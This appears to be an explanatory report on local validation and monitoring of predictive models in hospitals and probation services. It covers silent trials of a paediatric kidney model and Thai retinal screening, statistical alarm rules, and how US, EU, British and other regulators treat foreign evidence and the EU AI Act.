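The length of a silent trial depends mainly on how soon outcomes occur. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the software made a hidden prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and that researchers checked the predictions against actual stays month by month. If a yes-or-no outcome affected 10% of that many patients, six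 months would produce about 105 outcomes, enough to measure the O/E ratio to within about 20%.

A silent trial of a ten-year heart-risk model can't wait for outcomes, but within weeks it can test the inputs, the software and the share of people flagged. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier event that is correlated with the outcome. A probation service, for example, could use arrests in the first three months after release. This would help check how well the model ranks people by risk, but not whether its stated risks are accurate, because early arrests are less common than two-year reconvictions.

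Silent trials are fairly easy to approve because they don't affect anyone's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service. Hospital managers could approve the trial as a service evaluation, and the team then used the findings to choose the software's settings and write its safety case.

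A supplier's statement that a model "passed a silent trial" doesn't mean much by itself. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one. Most reported the AUC or similar measures, but far fewer described checking the software's output against clinicians' findings in the same patients. A buyer should ask what the analysts compared the scores with and how many cases they checked.

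### A kidney model that flagged every scan

A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. These children usually have repeat scans for years, and some have painful tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on stored scans.

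From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' scans without telling the doctors the results. The AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 0%, which means the model flagged all 523 scans.

The main cause of the model's poor performance was a difference in the image files. The original scans were JPEGs, a compressed format, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. When the team saved the new scans as JPEGs before scoring them, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected differences between the patients. The new children were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

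A deployer could have spotted this fault in the first week without outcome data, because a model that flags everybody is obviously broken. Local validation on converted files would have missed it.

The team retrained the model on both sets of scans, then checked the repair in a second silent trial on 711 new patients. The AUC was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. At those rates the model flags about 366 scans, and only about 73 of them show a kidney that needed surgery. The team had aimed for a sensitivity of 90%, so a higher threshold might avoid flagging some of the children who didn't need surgery.

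Kwong and colleagues also found a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they could measure. It was 100% for girls, but that result is based on six obstructed kidneys and is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 eye doctors, half of them in Bangkok. Its national programme screens people with diabetes by photographing the retina, but was reaching fewer than half of them each year, partly because it lacked trained staff to grade the photographs. Google had built software to do the grading and tested it on the programme's stored photographs.

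*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared deep learning software with the programme's own graders on 25,326 photographs. The software's sensitivity for disease that needs a referral was 97%, compared with 73% for the graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders.

Two features of the study made these figures too high. Specialists checked few of the photographs that both the software and the grader had called healthy, so the study missed most cases that both had overlooked. Allowing for this, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 86% for the software and 61% for the graders. They also left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15%) because the software, the grader or both had judged them ungradable, although a clinic still has to decide what to do for those patients.

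Google researchers then spent eight months visiting 11 Thai clinics that were using the software. Before it arrived, nurses emailed photographs to a specialist in batches and typically waited one to two weeks for an answer, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). The software was meant to give an answer while the patient was still at the clinic.

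Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, MIT Technology Review reported. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking photographs, and some were frustrated because they could see no disease in the rejected images. The software also had to upload each image over a slow internet connection. One nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours, with people waiting since six in the morning.

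In a rough calculation, rejected photographs more than double a clinic's referrals. Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 12% have disease that needs a referral, about the share in the 2019 photographs. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, the software refers 152 people if it rejects no photographs. If it rejects the photographs of 200 people and the clinic refers all of them, total referrals rise to 321, and most of the extra people are healthy.

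Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the rules during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led to an automatic referral. This avoided unnecessary journeys but used specialists' time, which the software was meant to save.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the software graded well in real use. This larger study ran at nine Thai clinics from December 2018 to March 2020. The software screened 7,651 patients, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91%, compared with 85% for the specialists, and specificity was 95% for both. This category is narrower than the 2019 study's, so the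 two sensitivities are not directly comparable.

The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in the same journal, noted that slow internet, camera faults and the lack of shared electronic records still had no validated solutions. The news site HIT Consultant reports that Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, and that it has been used for more than 600,000 screenings so far.

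A silent trial in one of these clinics would have revealed the rejected images and slow uploads, but not nurses retaking photographs or patients losing a day's work, because nobody acts on hidden results. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about staff workload. After the silent trial, a deployer should therefore launch at a few sites first and have experts check every case there, as the nine Thai clinics did.

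### Why outcomes mislead after launch

The deployer has to keep checking the model after launch, but if a tool that predicts reoffending within two years develops a fault today, complete outcome data won't show it for two years.

Staff also act on the scores. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 of 1,000 people will have the outcome, and it flags 200 of the 1,000, each with a 30% risk. Staff treat the flagged people, and the treatment prevents half of the outcomes they would have had.

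| | People | Outcomes predicted | Outcomes if nobody acts | Outcomes when staff act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.70, and sensitivity appears to fall from 60% to 43%, although the model is as accurate as before and its use has prevented 30 outcomes. An analyst who mistook the lower ratio for model error might halve the predictions for the flagged group, from 30% to 15%. If staff treat people at 20% or above, they would then treat nobody and would no longer prevent those 30 outcomes.

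In probation, the opposite error can also occur, because closer supervision can raise the recorded reoffending rate and make a tool that overstates risk look accurate.

The results for people below the threshold are more reliable, because staff do nothing extra for them. In the example, their O/E ratio is still 1.00. If it rises, either the model has begun to understate their risk or staff are giving low scorers less care than before, and either problem needs attention.

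Other measures don't need outcome data. The deployer can track missing inputs, the share of people flagged and the average score every week. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also lists how often staff override the software, how many further investigations it leads to, and how results differ between groups of patients and types of equipment. The deployer should record what staff did for each person the model flagged. If staff did nothing for most of them, treatment can't explain a fall in the outcome rate.

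If a treatment programme has fewer places than there are high scorers, the service can allocate the places by lottery. The outcomes of people who miss out show what happens to high scorers without the programme, and comparing the two groups shows whether the programme works.

### A quarterly alarm

A model's accuracy varies over time even when nothing is wrong. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a covid-19 model whose AUC moved between 0.66 and 0.74 in the 19 weeks after launch. The deployer needs a rule for deciding when a change is too large to be due to chance.

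Suppose a model's predictions add up to 50 outcomes in a quarter and 70 occur. For a fairly rare outcome, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of the expected number:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\sqrt{\text{expected}}} = \frac{70-50}{\sqrt{50}} = 2.8$$

The result is 2.8 standard deviations above expectation, which chance alone would produce about once in 230 quarters. The expected number is also uncertain, and allowing for this reduces 2.8 to 2.6 if the deployer set the baseline using 346 local outcomes, as in the earlier sample-size example.

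A sensible rule is to investigate when outcomes reach two standard deviations above the expected number (65 or more) and to suspend the model at three (72 or more) unless someone can explain the excess. A ministry monitoring ten hospitals of this size would get about one false warning a year at the two-standard-deviation threshold.

A quarterly check often misses smaller errors. If outcomes run 20% above expectation, a typical quarter has 60 against an expected 50, which is 1.4 standard deviations too many. Over a year the total is 240 against an expected 200, or 2.8 standard deviations too many. The deployer should therefore keep a running total as well.

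If 30 outcomes occur when the model predicted 50, the shortfall is also unlikely to be chance, but it may mean that treatment is working.

Someone has to act on the alarm, and the deployer should name that person before launch:

1. The analyst tells the model's named owner, such as a hospital's medical director or a regional head of probation, within days.
2. Technical staff check whether the software version, the inputs or the way staff record outcomes has changed, and run the acceptance test again.
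3. Clinicians or probation officers review recent cases for changes in care, policing or the people they see.
4. The owner decides whether to keep, correct or suspend the model, and tells the staff who use it and the supplier.

The owner needs the authority to suspend the model without the supplier's agreement. Staff also need a way to work without the model, which the Dutch probation services lacked when they learned of OxRec's faults. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that studies repeatedly called for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but seldom showed how organisations monitor or retire them.

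### Recurring local validation and its cost

*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls from researchers for every site to test a model before using it and throughout its use. *From bedside to bench* also recommends repeated validation, but notes that testing a tool already in use has its own difficulties.

Toronto's file-format problem strongly supports testing at each site, because no study at another hospital could have found it. Suppliers' own evidence is also thin. A study reported by HealthDay (2026) found that only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial.

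American survey data show how far hospitals are from doing this. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed hospitals' answers about the predictive models in their patient-record software:

| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked for bias in all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |
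| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58.1% |
| Did not know who had developed their models | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Hospitals reported these checks themselves, and the survey did not ask how they did them. A hospital that once calculated a sensitivity counts the same as one that measures calibration every month, so the true share with adequate monitoring is probably lower. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used predictive models, and that 74% of those hospitals got at least some from the company that supplies their record software. Such companies sell to many hospitals, so a buyer's own patients may have contributed little or no data to the model.

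Richer hospitals, members of hospital groups and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test models on their own patients, according to Healthcare Dive's summary of a study of the 2023 survey. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* lists tasks that require skilled hospital staff, including preparing data and validating, monitoring and recalibrating the model. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began a certification scheme that covers monitoring and validation, HIT Consultant (2026) reports. The scheme is voluntary, so it may do little for hospitals that can't afford the work.

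A small hospital may have too few patients for a full validation every year to be useful, even if it can afford one. If it scores 300 patients a year and 30 have the outcome, a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio between 0.70 and 1.43 in a single year. Annual validation would mostly measure chance, and recalibrating the model each time would make a good model worse.

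Checks of inputs and software need few cases and little statistical skill, so every site can count missing inputs and flagged people each week and run the acceptance test after each update. Like small countries, small hospitals that use the same version of a model can pool their outcomes through a health ministry or hospital group. Ten hospitals with 300 outcomes a year in total could measure their average ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) to within about 12%.

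Recurring local validation should therefore supplement external validation, which remains the cheapest way to rule out a bad model before buying it. Large hospitals can repeat the full study every year. Small ones should repeat it when the software version, equipment, treatment or something else changes, and otherwise rely on pooled results and a running total. A probation service that expects 20 violent reoffences a year would need about two and a half years to detect a 40% excess as clearly as the hospital in the alarm example did in one quarter. It should tell the courts that use its scores how large an error it could miss.

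## What regulators require as proof of local performance

Medical device law mostly applies to manufacturers, who must show that a product works for its intended patients. They can often do this with evidence from patients in another country, and the hospital that buys the product rarely has to test it again. Reoffending tools are not medical devices, so in most countries a probation service can start using one without asking any regulator.

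### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval for the riskiest medical devices. Its rule on foreign studies, *Research conducted outside the United States*, allows it to grant that approval on foreign clinical data alone if the data apply to the US population and US medical practice. Competent researchers must also have done the studies, and the FDA must be able to confirm the data, by inspecting the site if necessary.

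A model's accuracy changes abroad partly because the patient population (its case mix) and medical practice differ. The FDA described how it judges both factors in a 2015 draft guidance. According to the National Law Review, the agency looks at differences in race, ethnicity, age and sex between foreign and American patients. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery says that different standards of care abroad can make the agency less willing to rely on foreign data.

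Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. According to the FDA, a separate rule on how researchers conduct clinical studies also covers this route. That rule concerns data quality, and Morgan Lewis' *FDA issues final rule on data acceptance from clinical investigations* notes that the agency should still consider whether a study applies to American patients. A well-run Korean study can therefore be weak evidence for a hospital in Texas.

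The FDA's guidance on AI devices, issued in January 2025, is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The draft recommends what manufacturers should submit and how they should maintain a product after launch. Even the final guidance will not bind manufacturers, who may use any other approach that satisfies the law.

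The FDA has finalized one piece of AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It explains how a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance by describing them and how it will test them. The plan can include changes that differ between sites, so a manufacturer could recalibrate a model for each hospital without a new application if the approved plan covers this.

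The FDA never reviews some risk models. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that advises clinicians from FDA device regulation, if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. A simple calculator with a public formula may qualify, so a doctor may be using one that no one has approved.

None of these rules requires hospitals to validate a model on their own patients. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance for hospitals. It advises them to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they can test it on data that represent the hospital's patients, and then to monitor the tool in use. The guidance is voluntary, but it comes closest to a local validation requirement for American hospitals.

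### The European Union's device rules

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs clinical evidence that its product is safe and works as intended for the patients it names. Independent organisations called notified bodies check this evidence for all but the lowest-risk products, including most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer can then put a CE mark on the product and sell it in every member state.

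The regulation accepts evidence from outside the EU and does not require data from each country where the product is sold. A single CE mark covers both the Netherlands and Romania, although SCORE2 needs a different baseline in each. A ministry therefore has to check for itself that software sold in its country uses the right baseline.

After launch, the manufacturer must collect data on how the product performs, report serious incidents and keep its clinical evaluation up to date. A hospital that programs a published formula into its own record system can use the software without a CE mark, but it must explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and review its experience of using the software. A hospital that has recalibrated SCORE2 could use its local validation in both the explanation and the review.

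### Britain's reliance on other regulators

Great Britain already accepts many foreign approvals and plans to accept more. About 90% of the medical devices in use there carry a CE mark, according to Sidley's *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (2026). Existing law allows the sale of CE-marked devices until June 2030 at the latest, and generally only until June 2028 for those certified under older EU rules.

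In October 2026 the UK government confirmed that it would recognise CE marks indefinitely. According to Law's *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (2026), this effectively shelves a plan to make manufacturers obtain a separate British mark. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that qualifying devices will not need a British review before sale, but the change still requires legislation and a vote in Parliament.

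The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, is preparing a second route for products approved in the United States, Canada or Australia. The MHRA (2025) says the route will include software. In *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, Latham & Watkins expects ministers to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and the route to open in 2028.

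A company could therefore test its software on patients in Korea and Germany, obtain a CE mark and sell the software to a hospital in Leeds without any data on British patients. The British rules concentrate on the period after sale. MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* (2026) explains that since June 2025 manufacturers have had to follow detailed rules on collecting data, report serious incidents and review their data periodically.

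These duties may not reveal a miscalibrated risk model. A manufacturer learns that a device overheats when somebody complains. But if a model predicts a 12% risk for people whose true risk is 6%, each patient receives a drug they didn't need, and no single case looks like an incident. Finding the error requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients, and the hospital is usually the only organisation that has both.

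### Regulators that test locally or provide test data

China accepts foreign trial data under a 2018 guideline, which asks manufacturers to consider differences in patients and clinical conditions. If these differences affect the results, the manufacturer may have to run another trial in China.

In China, the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, a state laboratory, has also built national collections of retina photographs and lung scans for testing software. It can compare competing products on the same images, which manufacturers haven't seen and so can't train on. But a national collection can't test a particular hospital's equipment. The Toronto kidney model failed because a file format changed, and a test on standardised national images would probably have missed that.

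In February 2026, India launched BODH, a platform where developers can test models on Indian health data without receiving the records. A platform like this would help a ministry choose between foreign models, especially if it reported calibration and results by region as well as AUC.

Singapore and Brazil rely more on other regulators. Singapore shortens its review of devices that regulators in Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan or the United States have approved. Brazil has a similar scheme that covers all of these except the EU. Neither scheme shows whether a model predicts risk accurately for local people, as SCORE2's errors among Chinese Singaporeans showed.

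### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI in medical devices that a notified body must check, and AI that law enforcement services use to assess someone's risk of reoffending.

Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must take account of the geographical setting where people will use it, as well as the context and the behaviour of the people there. This duty falls on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. (In the Act, "validation data" are for tuning a model during development, and "testing data" are for the independent check that researchers call validation.)

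Article 10 comes closer than anything else in these general laws to requiring local evidence, but it doesn't define how local a setting must be, so a provider might argue that Dutch data represent western Europe. It also sets no minimum number of outcomes and no limit on the O/E ratio. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions how it measured accuracy. A buyer can ask for accuracy figures for its own population, but the provider may have none.

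Under the EU AI Act, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, a deployer would have to examine the Dutch practice of counting voluntary work and childcare as employment. Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before they first use it. The Act does not explicitly require deployers to measure calibration on their own population.

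A deployer that substantially modifies a system can become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. A hospital that wants to recalibrate a model should therefore ask the provider to include recalibration in its original assessment of the product.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to reoffending tools from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

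The dates also depend on when a system entered use. A high-risk system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities have a final deadline. The Dutch justice inspectorate says the probation services must meet most requirements for OxRec by 2 August 2030. If they refit the model after December 2027, the new weights would probably count as a significant change, and the services would have to comply at once. The exemption therefore gives them a reason to keep the old Swedish weights longer. They could avoid having to comply at once by refitting OxRec before December 2027.

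Medical devices remain under the Act's full requirements because the July amendment moved only machinery to the part of the list of product laws with lighter obligations. Their position could change again under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules and amend the list. The Commission must specify by August 2027 which requirements it will relax where product laws already give equal protection.

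### Checking for bias under the amended Act

The July amendment removed one obstacle to local validation. Deployers can now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. A probation service could now calculate OxRec's O/E ratio for each ethnic group, which would have helped settle the argument over ethnic profiling.

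The service must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. It also can't pass the data to anyone else, including a foreign developer, so its own analysts would have to calculate the ratios. The amendment states that it creates no obligation to carry out such checks.

Dutch anti-discrimination rules are more demanding. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, classifies two of OxRec's items, neighbourhood and income, as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. A public body can use such items only under strict conditions, such as showing that they improve the tool substantially, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that it monitors the tool's quality continuously.

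*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found that the probation services had not met these conditions and had never compared OxRec with a version that left the two items out. The services had defended the neighbourhood item by saying that it changed scores by only 0 to 2% on average. An effect that small means less discrimination, but also makes it harder to argue that the item improves the tool enough to justify its use. Refitting OxRec on Dutch data with and without both items would show how much accuracy they add.

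### Whether OxRec counts as AI

The Act's requirements apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after launch, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions.

The probation services told the inspectorate that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the definition includes systems that *may* adapt, so adaptation is optional. It also considers OxRec able to infer, because a computer estimated the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners whose later offences were known. The inspectorate regards this as supervised machine learning, even though the method, Cox regression, is a standard statistical technique from the 1970s.

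Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* ("What falls under the AI Act"), agree that a system need not keep learning to count as AI. They are less certain that Cox regression involves inference, because people choose the inputs and how they combine, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can also discover combinations that nobody specified, such as a particularly high risk among young people with many convictions. A court could decide that inference requires this kind of discovery, which would exclude OxRec from the Act's definition of AI.

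Complexity does not cleanly separate statistics from machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues give the example of naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters. It is about as simple as Cox regression, yet computer scientists usually call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues also note that OxRec is meant to make predictions about new people, which is typical of machine learning, whereas classical statistics concentrates on explaining relationships.

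The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading. They exclude very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but OxRec combines many inputs in a way that no such rule could match. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question.

The inspectorate's decision that Static-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 are not AI because people devised their scoring rules is harder to defend. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that the exemption for human rules seems to be for software that does things like sort a customer database. The points in Static-99R also come from statistical research on reoffending. As a result, OxRec, which has a Dutch validation with calibration figures, faces strict requirements under the Act, while two tools with no known Dutch validation face none.

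Both a broad and a narrow reading of the Act have awkward consequences. The broad one would cover ordinary statistical formulas in schools, banks and hospitals, possibly including SCORE2 software, though not all of these uses are high-risk. The narrow one would exclude a formula that can affect whether someone goes to prison, even though the Act lists this use as high-risk. Coverage also depends on the medium, because a risk form that an officer fills in on paper is not machine-based, even if it uses the same points as the software.

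A European probation service would be wise to plan for the broad reading. The Commission's guidelines support it, and the chair of the Dutch data protection authority has named OxRec as an example of AI. A draft law would put that authority in charge of enforcement. The service should do most of what the Act requires on data, accuracy and monitoring anyway. Data protection law already requires a privacy assessment for tools like these, whether or not they are AI, and the Dutch services had not done one for any of the four.

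If OxRec is AI, its legality also depends on how officers use it. The EU AI Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling people. The inspectorate concluded that the ban does not cover OxRec because officers make the final assessment themselves, using other information. Officers' judgements usually matched OxRec's, and the inspectorate's argument is weaker if that is because they routinely copy the score.

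### Rules for prisons and probation

The clearest legal duty to revalidate a reoffending tool applies to PATTERN, which the US federal prison service uses on the population it was built for. PATTERN estimates whether someone will be arrested or return to prison within three years of release. Its result helps decide whether prisoners can use credits earned on rehabilitation programmes to leave prison early.

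The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US attorney general to review and statistically validate the federal prison risk assessment system every year and publish the results. The review must compare reoffending rates among people in the same risk category to find unjustified differences between demographic groups, which the attorney general must reduce as far as possible.

This requirement is stricter than anything in the EU AI Act. Reviewers working under it found errors in how an early version calculated scores, and the justice department replaced that version in 2022. Even an annual check can't provide current figures, because a 2026 report can include only people released by 2023.

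The duty covers only the federal system. States make their own rules, so Wisconsin could use COMPAS before completing a state validation. In *Ewert*, the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted that country's duty to cover any information its prison service uses about prisoners, so the duty applies to Static-99R whether or not the tool counts as AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation in October 2024. Its main principle is that AI should assist staff, not replace them. It also covers "related digital technologies", so a service can't easily avoid it by calling its tool a statistical formula. But it is not binding and sets no minimum accuracy.

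### The regimes compared

| Rules and status in late 2026 | Is foreign evidence accepted? | Are local data required? | Who must supply the evidence? | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules: in force, AI guidance in draft | Yes, if it applies to US patients and practice | Not always | Manufacturer | Incident reports; some changes approved in advance |
| EU device rules: in force, reform proposed | Yes | Not from each country | Manufacturer | Manufacturer monitors and reports incidents |
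| Great Britain: CE marks accepted, indefinite recognition awaiting legislation | Yes, including whole approvals | No | Manufacturer | Manufacturer monitors and reports incidents |
| China: guideline from 2018 | Yes, after a comparison of patients and conditions | If the differences matter | Manufacturer | Manufacturer reports incidents |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI: voluntary | Yes | Recommended | Hospital, with the supplier's help | Hospital monitors |
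| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the data fit the setting | Data must take account of the setting | Provider | Provider and deployer both monitor |
| PATTERN under the First Step Act: in force | Not relevant to a home-built tool | Yes, every year | US attorney general | Published yearly validation |
| Council of Europe recommendation: not binding | Principles only | Principles only | Prison and probation services | Staff keep responsibility for decisions |

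### Reliance or local proof

The MHRA argues that its new routes, which rely on foreign approvals, will give patients quicker access to devices and save manufacturers from paying twice for similar reviews. It wants to concentrate its own approval process on products that are new to the world, including AI. If Britain stopped accepting CE marks, manufacturers would need new approvals for most of the devices its hospitals use.

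Small countries have the most to gain from looser requirements for local evidence. If a regulator required 200 local outcomes before approving a model, and the country recorded 20 a year, the study would take ten years. The manufacturer would probably have replaced the software by then. A manufacturer might not apply at all if the study cost more than it expected to earn there.

Delay also harms patients if the model works. In the earlier example, the model had a net benefit of 0.047 where 10% of people have the outcome. A country with that outcome rate that scores 10,000 people a year would lose the equivalent of about 470 correct flags for each year it waits.

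The same model can do harm in another country. If only 4% of people there have the outcome, and the model still flags 80% of them and a third of everyone else, it flags 32 people who have it and 320 who do not out of every 1,000. At the same 10% treatment threshold:

$$\text{net benefit} = 0.032 - \frac{0.320}{9} = -0.004$$

Using the model would be slightly worse than treating nobody, even if the foreign regulator had reviewed it perfectly. The approval was correct for a population where the outcome is two and a half times as common as it is locally.

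A foreign regulator is still better placed to check most of the product. Its inspectors can examine the code, the security and the quality of the original studies. These stay the same when the software is used abroad, so repeating that work in every country would be wasteful. But the base rate, the inputs and the care that patients receive do change. A ministry could have avoided the harm in the example by comparing its own base rate with the one in the approval documents and adjusting the threshold, without delaying the product for years.

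It is better to accept foreign approval of the product but require local evidence that its risk predictions are accurate. A hospital can often collect this evidence from old records before launch, or in the first months of use if decisions based on the model are easy to reverse. The current rules are weak because they seldom make anyone responsible for collecting it. A British hospital may assume that the MHRA has checked a model, when the MHRA has relied on a European notified body that reviewed evidence from somewhere else.

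A health ministry is the natural body to make responsible for local testing, because it can pool outcomes from small hospitals and is usually large enough to negotiate with the supplier. Making the manufacturer responsible for every local test would close the gap but disadvantage small countries. Making each hospital responsible would be unfair to small ones, whose results would mostly reflect chance.

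The argument for relying on foreign approval hardly applies to reoffending tools, because they usually have none. The EU AI Act will change this only a little, because providers of reoffending tools will assess their own systems before launch, although outside organisations will assess some other high-risk systems. The Dutch probation services commissioned their own OxRec software, so they could well count as its provider. In that case they would certify the tool themselves, having failed to notice its faults for seven years.
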